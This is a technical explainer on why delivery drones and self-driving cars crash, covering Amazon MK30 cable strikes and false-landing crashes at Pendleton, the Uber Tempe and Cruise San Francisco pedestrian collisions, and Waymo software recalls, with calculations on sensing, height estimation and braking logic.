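There are still reasons to suspect that a drone is more likely to hit something while climbing away from a delivery than while descending to it. A descending drone monitors the ground, where the parcel will land and where a child or dog might be. A climbing drone needs to see what is above it, through or around its own propellers. If its cameras can't see straight up, it depends on whatever it mapped on the way down. It may also be moving faster. An MK30 descends to a garden at about 1.4 m/s, while its climb from the depot averages 2.3 m/s.

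The Huntington Woods drone must have descended past the cable before striking it from below. Either it narrowly missed the cable on the way down, or it moved sideways before or during the climb, perhaps because of a gust or a shift in its position estimate. Track data like those the NTSB published for Tolleson might show which.

As a precaution, the drone can climb back through the column of air it has just descended through, which was clear on the way down. This requires it to hold its position to well under a metre while hovering, which ordinary satellite positioning can't guarantee. A slack cable also moves, because the wind swings it and the air flowing into the propellers from above can draw it towards them.

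### How thin a cable looks

At cruising speed, cables are too thin for a drone to detect, which is the usual explanation for these accidents. A cable 10 mm thick at 50 m spans about 0.011 degrees, roughly a fortieth of the width of the full moon. The table shows how quickly detection improves as a drone gets closer. The figures are for the camera and lidar assumed earlier, with the lidar sweeping the scene ten times a second.

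| Distance | Angle the cable spans | Width in the camera image | Gap between lidar scan lines | Chance that one sweep hits the cable | Chance of at least three hits in ten sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.011° | 0.5 pixel | 17 cm | 6% | 2% |
| 25 m | 0.023° | 1 pixel | 9 cm | 11% | 10% |
| 10 m | 0.057° | 2.5 pixels | 3.5 cm | 29% | 58% |
| 5 m | 0.11° | 5 pixels | 1.7 cm | 57% | 98% |

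The lidar columns describe the worst case, a cable parallel to the scan lines. A sweep then either runs along the cable or misses it entirely, and the chance of a hit is the cable's thickness divided by the gap between scan lines. If the cable lies across the scan lines, many lines cross it and a few pulses will usually land on it even at 50 m, though as scattered single points. The calculation also treats laser beams as infinitely thin and each sweep as an independent try. A real beam that widens by 0.1 degrees is almost 9 cm across at 50 m, so it touches the cable more often, but at most about a seventh of its light falls on the cable and the echo may be too faint to register.

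The last column matters because software shouldn't act on a single point, which could be a raindrop or an insect. Requiring three hits in a second removes most of that noise, but with that requirement the lidar misses the cable 98% of the time at 50 m and 42% at 10 m.

So a drone in forward flight has little chance of avoiding a cable. At 30 m/s it needs 105 m to stop, and at half that distance the cable is half a pixel wide in the camera assumed here. But neither of these drones was in forward flight. A drone climbing at 2.3 m/s can stop in about 1.7 m, and a cable 2 m overhead would be about 13 pixels wide. Thinness alone can't explain why an MK30 flew up into a cable that its customer could see from the ground. The sensors may not have been pointing at the cable, the software may not have recognised it, or the drone may have detected it but misjudged how far away it was.

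### Telling a cable from everything else

Cameras can detect cables better than the pixel widths suggest, because a cable is long. A black cable half a pixel wide against a bright sky darkens every pixel it crosses by up to half, and it may cross hundreds of them in a line. Trained software can detect that line even though no single pixel would reveal it. The background matters a great deal, because a cable seen from below is a dark line on the sky, while one seen from above runs across grass, paving and roof edges, and a garden is full of other thin, straight things such as fence rails and hosepipes. Both of the cables that MK30s struck would have been easier to find against the sky, provided a camera was looking up.

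The light was probably not the common factor. The Waco collision happened about half an hour after the sun was at its highest, by calculation. At 4:30 p.m. in Huntington Woods, the sun was about 5 degrees above the horizon, low enough to dazzle a camera facing south-west.

Detecting a cable in an image doesn't give its distance. In a single image, a 10 mm cable at 5 m looks the same as a 50 mm one at 25 m. A stereo pair of cameras can tell them apart, except when the cable runs parallel to the line joining the cameras. Every part of the cable then looks alike, so the software can't match points between the two images. A third camera out of line with the other two solves this, as does turning the whole drone slightly before it climbs.

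The strength of a cable's radar echo depends on the angle of the beam and the cable's material. Car radars work at around 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm, at which a smooth wire reflects much like a mirror. It returns a strong echo only from the point where the beam meets it at right angles. When a drone is directly above or below a level cable, that point is also the nearest one, so a radar pointing straight up or down is well placed to detect it. A forward-facing radar may have no such point in view. A radar with 1 GHz of bandwidth can distinguish objects whose distances from it differ by 15 cm, which is more than enough to tell a cable 4 m up from the lawn beneath it.

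The cables' material is a harder problem. Many fibre-optic cables that run to houses are made of glass, plastic and synthetic yarn, with little or no metal, so they reflect radar weakly. If the Huntington Woods cable was this type, radar would have helped little. Sensors that detect the magnetic field of a live power line would not have detected either cable, since neither carried mains current.

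Each of these detectors has a threshold, and lowering it reduces missed cables but increases false alarms. Suppose a detector checks ten images a second during the minute or so that a drone spends in and above a garden. At one false alarm per thousand images, almost half of all deliveries would have a false alarm. At one per million, about one delivery in 1,700 would have one, which is three or four a day at Amazon's present volume. The higher rate would make the service unusable if every alarm cancelled a delivery. It would be more tolerable if the drone just stopped for a second or two and looked again, which it can easily do at 2 m/s. A drone could therefore sensibly use a much lower threshold near the ground than at cruising height, where every false alarm means hard braking or a swerve.

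### Maps of lines

A drone that can't reliably detect cables could avoid them using a map of their locations. Amazon says its planning software already routes drones around power lines. This is easier for high-voltage lines, which are large, permanent and well mapped, than for the cables that run from the street to individual houses. An internet company's technician can hang one of these in an afternoon, and the company has little reason to record its height and position to within a metre.

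Cables can be surveyed from the air, but this takes more care than an ordinary survey. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a 10 mm cable is a thirtieth of a pixel wide. A 30 m length of it covers 0.3 m², so an aeroplane whose lidar fires eight pulses per square metre would land only two or three pulses on it. A slower survey drone firing 100 pulses per square metre would land about 30, enough to trace the cable's curve. Delivery drones could gather the same information themselves, since they pass through the air above a garden twice on every delivery. That wouldn't protect a drone on its first visit to a garden, though, and most visits were probably first visits 13 days into the Waco service.

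Even with a perfect map, an operator needs a wide margin around each cable to allow for errors in the drone's position. Keeping 5 m clear of a 20 m cable rules out about 280 m² of ground, which could be most of a small suburban garden, so an operator would have to refuse many addresses. Customers could help by marking wires on a photograph of their garden when they sign up. Brennan spotted the wire with the naked eye, though by then the drone was already beneath it.

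### Staying above the wires

The MK30 descends among the wires because it drops its parcels. A box released from 140 ft, where the drone begins its vertical descent, would land at up to 29 m/s (65 mph), with almost eleven times the energy of one dropped from 13 ft (4 m). Packaging can absorb only a limited amount of that energy. Wind could also carry a light box several metres off target, where it could hit someone in the next garden.

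American utility poles typically carry communication cables at around 18 to 25 ft, with power lines above them, and the cable to a house slopes down from there to near the eaves. An MK30 making a delivery therefore passes through this whole range twice, and when it hovers at 13 ft it may be level with one of the cables.

Lowering the parcel on a line, as Wing and Zipline do, avoids much of this. A snagged parcel is a minor problem compared with a snagged MK30, which weighs about 80 lb and carries a lithium-ion battery. The parcel can also arrive gently. The safety gain depends on the hovering height. Wing's aircraft hover at 25 ft, above most communication cables but about level with the power lines on many poles, so they still need a clear column of air. Zipline's hover at 300 ft, above practically everything in a residential street.

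A load on a long line swings like a pendulum. One swing back and forth takes about 5.5 seconds on Wing's line and 19 seconds on a 300 ft tether, too slow for the aircraft to correct quickly by moving itself. Zipline addresses this by putting thrusters on the carrier at the bottom of the line. A long line also makes the aircraft hover longer, which drains the battery, and someone on the ground might pull on the line. If the line catches on a branch or cable, the drone needs a way to release it so that the line doesn't hold the drone in place.

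Hovering high protects a drone only while it can stay there. If it has to land early, it descends through the same wires as an MK30, often with a fault, and a Wing drone making such a landing came down on a power line.

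## Drones that misjudged their height: the Pendleton test crashes, 2024

On 16 December 2024, less than ten months before the Tolleson collisions, two MK30s switched off their motors and fell to the ground at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. A wrong height reading had led their software to register a landing while they were still about 60 m up. Neither drone had hit anything before it fell.

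### Two falls in four minutes

The fullest account is Bloomberg's investigation, which appears in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a parcel at a mock house on the range and flew back to land on an asphalt pad. At 217 ft (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers. Without air resistance, it would have fallen for 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at 36 m/s (about 80 mph). Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 ft over a taxiway. One of the two caught fire, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*.

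RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The motors lost power because the software turned them off, not because they failed. The NTSB told the New York Post that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", as quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the wrong readings came from lidar sensors, which the update had made more susceptible to rain.

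The range staff had four minutes to save the second drone, less time than Amazon later had at Tolleson. Ordering it to land early might not have helped, because the first drone had failed while landing.

### Whether it was raining

Bloomberg describes light rain that morning, and Engadget reports that Amazon linked the software fault to the drizzle. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The record's weather code doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it means only that visibility and cloud were suitable for visual flight, which is possible in light drizzle.

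Both accounts could be accurate if the NTSB took its weather from a nearby station, as it did in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later MK30 crash at Pendleton. That station was one nautical mile away, and the observation was made 20 minutes after the impact. Such an observation could easily miss a brief shower over the test range. If it was dry, something other than rain produced the false height, and engineers may have found the weakness to rain while looking for the cause. The NTSB's finding about the update and the height reading doesn't depend on whether it rained.

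### How rain can produce a false height

When a lidar points straight down from 66 m, the echo from the ground takes 440 nanoseconds to return. An echo from a raindrop half a metre below the sensor takes about 3 nanoseconds, and the software would convert that to a height of half a metre.

A raindrop reflects very little of the beam, but it is close to the receiver. The strength of an echo falls with the square of the distance, so light scattered at 0.5 m arrives about 17,000 times as strongly as the same amount scattered at 66 m. A drop at 0.5 m could therefore return as strong an echo as asphalt at 66 m while scattering only one 17,000th as much light. Wet asphalt is also darker than dry asphalt, which weakens the true echo.

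The sensor's software has to choose which echo to report as the ground. In rain, the last echo is usually the best choice because the ground lies behind the drops, while the first may come from a drop. The software also ignores echoes below some threshold. Lowering that threshold lets the lidar find dark ground from higher up, but also lets in weaker echoes from rain, mist and dust. An update that altered either setting could have made the MK30's lidar more vulnerable without any change to the hardware. What Amazon's update changed is not public.

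### From a wrong height to a fall

Once the drones had misjudged their height, the rest of their software could have worked as designed. The planner lays out a path down to the pad, and the controller follows it until the drone lands. The motors then have to stop, because spinning propellers can injure anyone who approaches and a drone that keeps correcting its position on the ground can tip over. The software therefore needs a test for whether the drone has landed, and at Pendleton a false height was evidently enough to pass it.

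The estimated height and the end of the planned path were both zero, so the controller had no error to correct. Cutting the motors would have been correct if the drone had been on the pad. As the drone fell, the false height would still have placed it on the ground, and so would not have prompted the controller to restart the motors.

The accelerometers would have registered the fall immediately, since they read 1 g on a stationary drone and close to zero on one in free fall. If the software had used that reading to restart the motors after 0.3 seconds, and the propellers had needed another 0.5 seconds to reach full thrust, the drone would have dropped about 3 m and been falling at 8 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would have taken another 6 m, leaving the first drone more than 55 m up. This estimate is optimistic, since a drone without power may tumble, but there was plenty of height to spare.

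The same false reading does different harm in other parts of a flight. If the estimate exceeds the true height by an error *e*, the controller moves the drone until the estimate matches the target, so that

true height = target height − e.

A drone set to hover at 4 m with an estimate 3 m too high will hover 1 m above the grass. If its estimate is 50 m too low and its planned cruise height is 60 m, it will climb to 110 m. If the reading is stuck at zero, it will keep climbing, because climbing doesn't change the reading. Even a perfect planner can't help in these cases, since it plans from the same wrong height.

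### Why a second sensor may not help

Drones usually measure height in several ways. A barometer measures air pressure, which falls by about 12 pascals for each metre climbed near sea level. It works in rain and darkness, but a small change in the weather can shift its reading by several metres. Satellite positioning also measures height, but usually less accurately than horizontal position. Lidar is accurate to centimetres when its echo comes from the ground.

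The filter's weighting of these sources can make things worse when the most accurate one fails. Suppose the barometer correctly reads 50 m, with a typical error of 2 m, and the lidar falsely reads 0 m, with a supposed error of 0.1 m. If the filter weights each reading by one over the square of its error, the result is

h = (50/2² + 0/0.1²) / (1/2² + 1/0.1²) ≈ 0.12 m.

The correct barometer has moved the height estimate by 12 cm. Combining sensors this way reduces small random errors but protects poorly against a single large one.

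A designer could require two sensors to agree before the motors stop. How much this helps depends on whether the same conditions disturb both. Suppose rain falls during 1% of landings, and each sensor gives a false ground reading in 1% of rainy landings and never in dry weather. Each sensor is then wrong in one landing in 10,000. The table shows how often both would be wrong at once for an operator with 6,000 landings a day.

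| How the two failures are related | Chance that both are wrong in one landing | Average time between such landings |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other or to the weather | 1 in 100 million | 46 years |
| Both happen only in rain, but otherwise independently | 1 in 1 million | 5½ months |
| The same raindrops disturb both sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 40 hours |

Multiplying the two failure rates without considering the weather gives the first row. Two identical lidars side by side are probably closer to the third row. A lidar and a barometer make a better pair, because drops of water in a laser beam don't change the air pressure.

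Amazon says its engineers looked for single points of failure in the MK30, such as one power source supplying both a component and its backup. A height reading shared by several computers is the same sort of weakness. If the drone's monitoring computer and backup controller use the same false height, they will also treat the drone as landed.

Sensors can also disagree without either one being faulty. In October 2024, a DJI M300 survey drone flying about 1 m above the Thames in London stopped to avoid a pier, lost height and dropped into the river. Investigators did not determine the cause. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13* (2025), published by CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation, suggests that the barometer and a downward infrared sensor gave conflicting heights. Water reflects infrared light weakly, and waves disturb the reflection. The theory is reasonable, but CHIRP's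 board based it on a short summary and the drone's manual.

### What a plausibility check would have caught

Even without a second sensor, software can check whether a change in height is physically possible. If a drone's height reading goes from 50 m to 0 m in 0.1 seconds, the implied speed is

50 m / 0.1 s = 500 m/s,

about one and a half times the speed of sound. A drone already descending at 1.4 m/s could drop only 19 cm in that time, even if its motors stopped at the start. The reading must be wrong, and the software can reject it without knowing anything about rain.

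Many filters include a version of this check. They predict the next height from the last estimate and the accelerometer data, then reject any reading too far from the prediction. For example, the predicted height might be 50 m with a typical error of 0.3 m, and the lidar's typical error might be 0.1 m. A lidar reading of zero would then differ from the prediction by about 158 times the combined error, and a common limit is around five times.

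The limit can't be too strict, because a true reading can also jump. When a drone flies in over a 6 m roof, it is suddenly 6 m closer to the surface below, and at ten readings a second that looks like a descent at 60 m/s. Software can allow for this by checking the barometer. If the barometer reading has hardly changed, the software can update its estimate of the surface's height instead of the drone's altitude.

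Long runs of false readings are harder to filter out. Some filters reject a sensor for several seconds and then start accepting it again, on the assumption that the filter itself has gone wrong. In steady rain, such a filter would only delay the error. A gradual error can also pass a rate-of-change check, since a reading that sinks from 50 m to zero over 25 seconds looks like an ordinary descent at 2 m/s. The NTSB's published findings don't give the sequence of readings at Pendleton, so it is unclear whether such a check would have caught them. An abrupt false zero seems more likely than a gradual decline if individual raindrops produced the echoes.

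A person can make the same comparison. Under the delivery manual of the American company DroneUp, the pilot compares the lidar height with the programmed height before releasing a parcel and corrects any discrepancy. This is sensible while a drone hovers, but at Pendleton the motors cut as soon as the drones wrongly detected a landing, so no pilot could have stepped in.

The drone can also use its motors to check whether it is on the ground. If it reduces thrust by 30% while standing on the pad, its accelerometers still read 1 g because the pad holds it up. In the air, they would read 0.7 g. An airborne drone would lose about 6 cm of height during a 0.2-second test, and rain in the lidar beam would not affect the result. Software should require strong evidence before it stops the motors, because stopping them at 66 m is much more harmful than leaving them running for an extra second on the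 pad.

### The contact switches Amazon removed

The MK27, the model before the MK30, had a more direct way to detect the ground. Two metal prongs on its underside, which engineers call squat switches, moved inwards when it touched down. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 accepted a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading could stop the motors in flight only if one of the switches had also jammed inwards.

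Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30, and Bloomberg could not establish why. They may have wanted to save weight and cost. Or, although the MK30 still lands at the end of every flight, the switches may have seemed less necessary because it drops its parcels from about 13 ft, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in a customer's garden.

Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the missing switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume a replaced system would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that its design met the FAA's requirements.

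Kudrna has a point, as switches can jam with mud or ice and their benefit depends on the software that reads them. Under the MK27's reported rule, though, the lidar alone probably couldn't have stopped the motors at 66 m. Kudrna also said that Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading can't cause an accident, which implies that one could before. The crashes are therefore a good argument for an independent check that the drone has landed, whether by a switch or something else. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders can't judge whether its inputs would fail together in rain.

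### The pause and the fix

Amazon kept delivering for a month after the crashes. It stopped on 17 January 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries* (2025). The drones that crashed were testing a new version of the software, so the delivery fleet may have been flying with an older one. Amazon spokesperson Sam Stephenson told *Flying* that the pause was for a software upgrade and that the crashes were not the "primary reason" for it, but he could not say whether the upgrade was linked to the software in the crashes.

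Amazon instead attributed the pause to dust in Arizona, which it had found could disturb an altitude sensor. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because dust and rain both put small particles between a lidar and the ground, and a fix that stopped a single false echo from determining the drone's measured height would help with both. Amazon wrote that it "hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights", which can only be true of delivery flights, since two test drones had crashed.

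During the pause, on 21 February, another MK30 crashed at Pendleton. Amazon's staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and one of them flew a commercial drone above the hovering MK30 to test its response. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and hit the ground. The NTSB attributed the crash to the failure to keep clear of the cart and did not explain the climb. Perhaps the software did not register the landing, so it resumed the ascent that normally follows a delivery, which would be the reverse of the December error. Damage from hitting the cart could also explain some of the drone's behaviour.

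On 12 March, the FAA approved a test plan that validated many software updates to the MK30, including changes to its altitude sensing. Deliveries resumed in late March. Amazon said that it had rigorously tested the changes and that the MK30 had made 5,166 test flights, totalling 908 hours. Those figures cover all MK30 test flights to date, so they don't show how many included the fix.

### Testing again after every change

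Flight totals would be weak evidence even if every flight had used the new software. A run of 5,166 flights without a given failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure happens less than once in about 1,700 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would still allow three failures a day. A fault that appears only in rain could also go undetected through any number of dry flights.

After changing the software that reads a height sensor, engineers need to repeat the tests that the change could affect. They can run lidar data recorded on earlier flights in rain and dust through the new version and look for heights that differ from the old version's. They can run the new software on a flying drone without letting it control the motors, and spray water under the sensor on a test stand. They can also fly one updated drone before a second, which limits the damage if the update is bad.

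Flight tests remain necessary but need precautions. CHIRP cites a British safety notice, SN-2025/004, that recommends a test flight after any update or modification. On 2 April 2024, a Malloy Aeronautics T005 drone crashed at White Waltham Airfield, west of London, during a flight to validate an update that added automatic tracking. When the pilot selected automatic mode, the software commanded too much thrust. The drone climbed, veered left and came down on two parked aeroplanes. The pilot's first command to end the flight had no effect because the software ignored that controller in automatic mode, and only a backup controller worked. The company then limited the drone's tilt to 30° for initial tests, with the limit to be raised in steps, and changed its procedures to ensure that its simulators matched the finished product.

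Software can also wrongly stop a drone even when all its sensors are working correctly. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in October 2025 on a drone that crashed in woodland while approaching a landing site beside Coventry Hospital. The drone was on its sixth consecutive flight in preparation for a demonstration. It crashed because of a software bug combined with a safety pilot's controller that was still set to "disarm", which stops the motors. Testing the software with both controllers in matching positions would not have exposed the bug, just as a test flight in dry weather would not expose a lidar's trouble with rain.

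## Planning failures in self-driving cars: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A vehicle can detect an obstacle in time and still hit it if the planner wrongly predicts where the obstacle will go or chooses the wrong response. The public records of Amazon's drone crashes are too limited to show whether that happened. Much fuller public records exist for two crashes in which self-driving cars hit pedestrians at night, including what each car's software calculated in the last seconds.

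### Tempe: a forecast that kept starting again

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car carried a lidar with a range of over 100 m, eight radars and eleven cameras, and recorded no faults in them.

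The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the other distances follow from the car's recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 101 m | Other | Stationary |
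| 4.2 s | 81 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along that lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the planner steers to pass on the right |
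| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the planner orders a gentle slowdown |

The software forecast each object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions, as if the object had just appeared.

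The woman was walking steadily. Judging by the lane widths, she covered about 30 ft in those 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 m/s. Two lidar positions a second apart would have been enough to measure her speed and forecast that she and the car would reach the same spot at the same time, without knowing whether the object was a person or a bicycle.

Keeping her history might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross. At 3.9 seconds it had labelled her a vehicle for long enough to use her recent positions, but it still forecast that she would travel along the lane, because vehicles usually do. Even if it had labelled her a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road there, since it assigned that goal only near crosswalks. It could have inferred a crossing from her movement only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber's fleet had driven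 this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

The wrong forecast also led to a bad plan. The system treated the pedestrian as stationary 1.5 seconds before impact, so it planned to steer around her on the right, which was the direction she was walking.

A correct forecast would have helped even 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was 48 m away. By calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's own braking limits if the brakes had responded at once.

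### One second of waiting

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when it began.

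After the one-second wait, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. This design was flawed because the wait began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent the collision. Unless the obstacle moved away or the forecast changed, the car would need even harder braking a second later, so the software would only slow it gently, and avoiding the collision would depend on the person in the driver's seat.

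The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

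Without the wait, the car would have begun braking at 1.2 seconds. If braking had built up at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman crossed the road. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 of them and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours the system. Uber's software recognised the danger only slightly later than 1.4 seconds before impact, which suggests that the car's response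 mattered at least as much as its prediction of her path. Slowing down also gives a pedestrian more time to get clear.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Such manoeuvres are dangerous. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode in the 18 months before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

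The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *C* the harm of hitting it and *F* the harm of a needless emergency stop. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the better choice when

p C > (1 − p) F, or p > F / (C + F).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake hard whenever the probability of hitting someone is above about 0.1%. With imperfect sensors, a car that followed this rule might brake so often that people would not want to ride in it or drive behind it, so engineers want the car to wait for better evidence before braking.

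Waiting does no harm while the car has more room than it needs to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Uber's car could have spent a second checking and still had 87 m left. The wait should end at the last moment when the car can still stop, but Uber's rule started the wait after that moment.

The car can also brake gently while it checks. At 20 m/s, a car stops in 29 m if it immediately brakes at 7 m/s², and in 49 m if it waits a second first. Braking at 3 m/s² during that second shortens the 49 m to 39 m, and a false alarm then causes only a brief slowdown.

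Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with different software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber removed the wait before braking in stages, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

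Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 25 mph stops in less than 9 m, so it rarely has to act on a doubtful detection far ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: a pull-over with a person under the car

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) as it tried to pull over. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

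Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and submitted Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times below are relative to the taxi's impact with the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane |
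| −0.25 s | The taxi, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| +1.83 s | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | The taxi comes to its final rest |

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own figures suggest otherwise. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been just early enough, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that moment. As Exponent argued, a human driver would probably have spent those 2.1 seconds reacting, but software can react much faster.

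The taxi was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and its forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, and the taxi sped up slightly in the seconds after the Nissan hit her in the next lane. Braking as soon as that crash happened would probably have prevented the second impact.

The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software chose its response partly based on where the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where the lidars used for this could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The response to a frontal impact would have been an emergency stop, but the response to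 a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place and moved the car forward. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had located the point of impact correctly or had a correct map.

Object labels mattered less in San Francisco than in Tempe, because Cruise's software responded to anything other than a vehicle as if it were a person. After the collision, the software still had to locate the person. The left-hand camera had her legs in view until the car came to rest, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. It stopped the car only because one wheel was turning differently from the rest, which it treated as a vehicle fault.

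Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible because a car standing in traffic endangers others, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Cruise's software had no such check between stopping and moving off.

On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and a week later it recalled the software on 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that an update would have kept the car stationary in the same circumstances. It also says the car "braked aggressively" before contact, although it had slowed by only half a mile per hour when contact occurred.

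Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%. The crash therefore doesn't refute the estimate, but it is evidence for the more frequent end of the range.

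Cruise handled the aftermath badly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise tried to play the regulators the full video, sometimes over a faulty connection, but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

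### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, which like Wing is a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has recalled its software repeatedly, usually by updating cars it owns. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers 672 cars that were at risk of hitting poles. The company fixed the problem by changing both the software and the map.

Waymo's May 2025 recall concerned chains and gates across the road, which are as hard for a car to detect as cables are for a drone. It covered 1,212 cars, all of which Waymo had already fixed by 26 December 2024 (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025). There had been 16 collisions and no injuries (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*). Waymo blamed how its software either detected or responded to the barriers, so it is unclear whether sensing or planning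 was at fault.

Later recalls mostly concern what the cars did about things they had detected:

- In December 2025, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025).
- In May 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) described cars on faster roads that might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.
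- In June 2026, Waymo reported that cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

In the flood and construction faults, the planner appears to have weighed a danger against other goals when it should have ruled the road out. In drone terms, it used a soft constraint where it needed a hard one, though Waymo does not describe its software this way.

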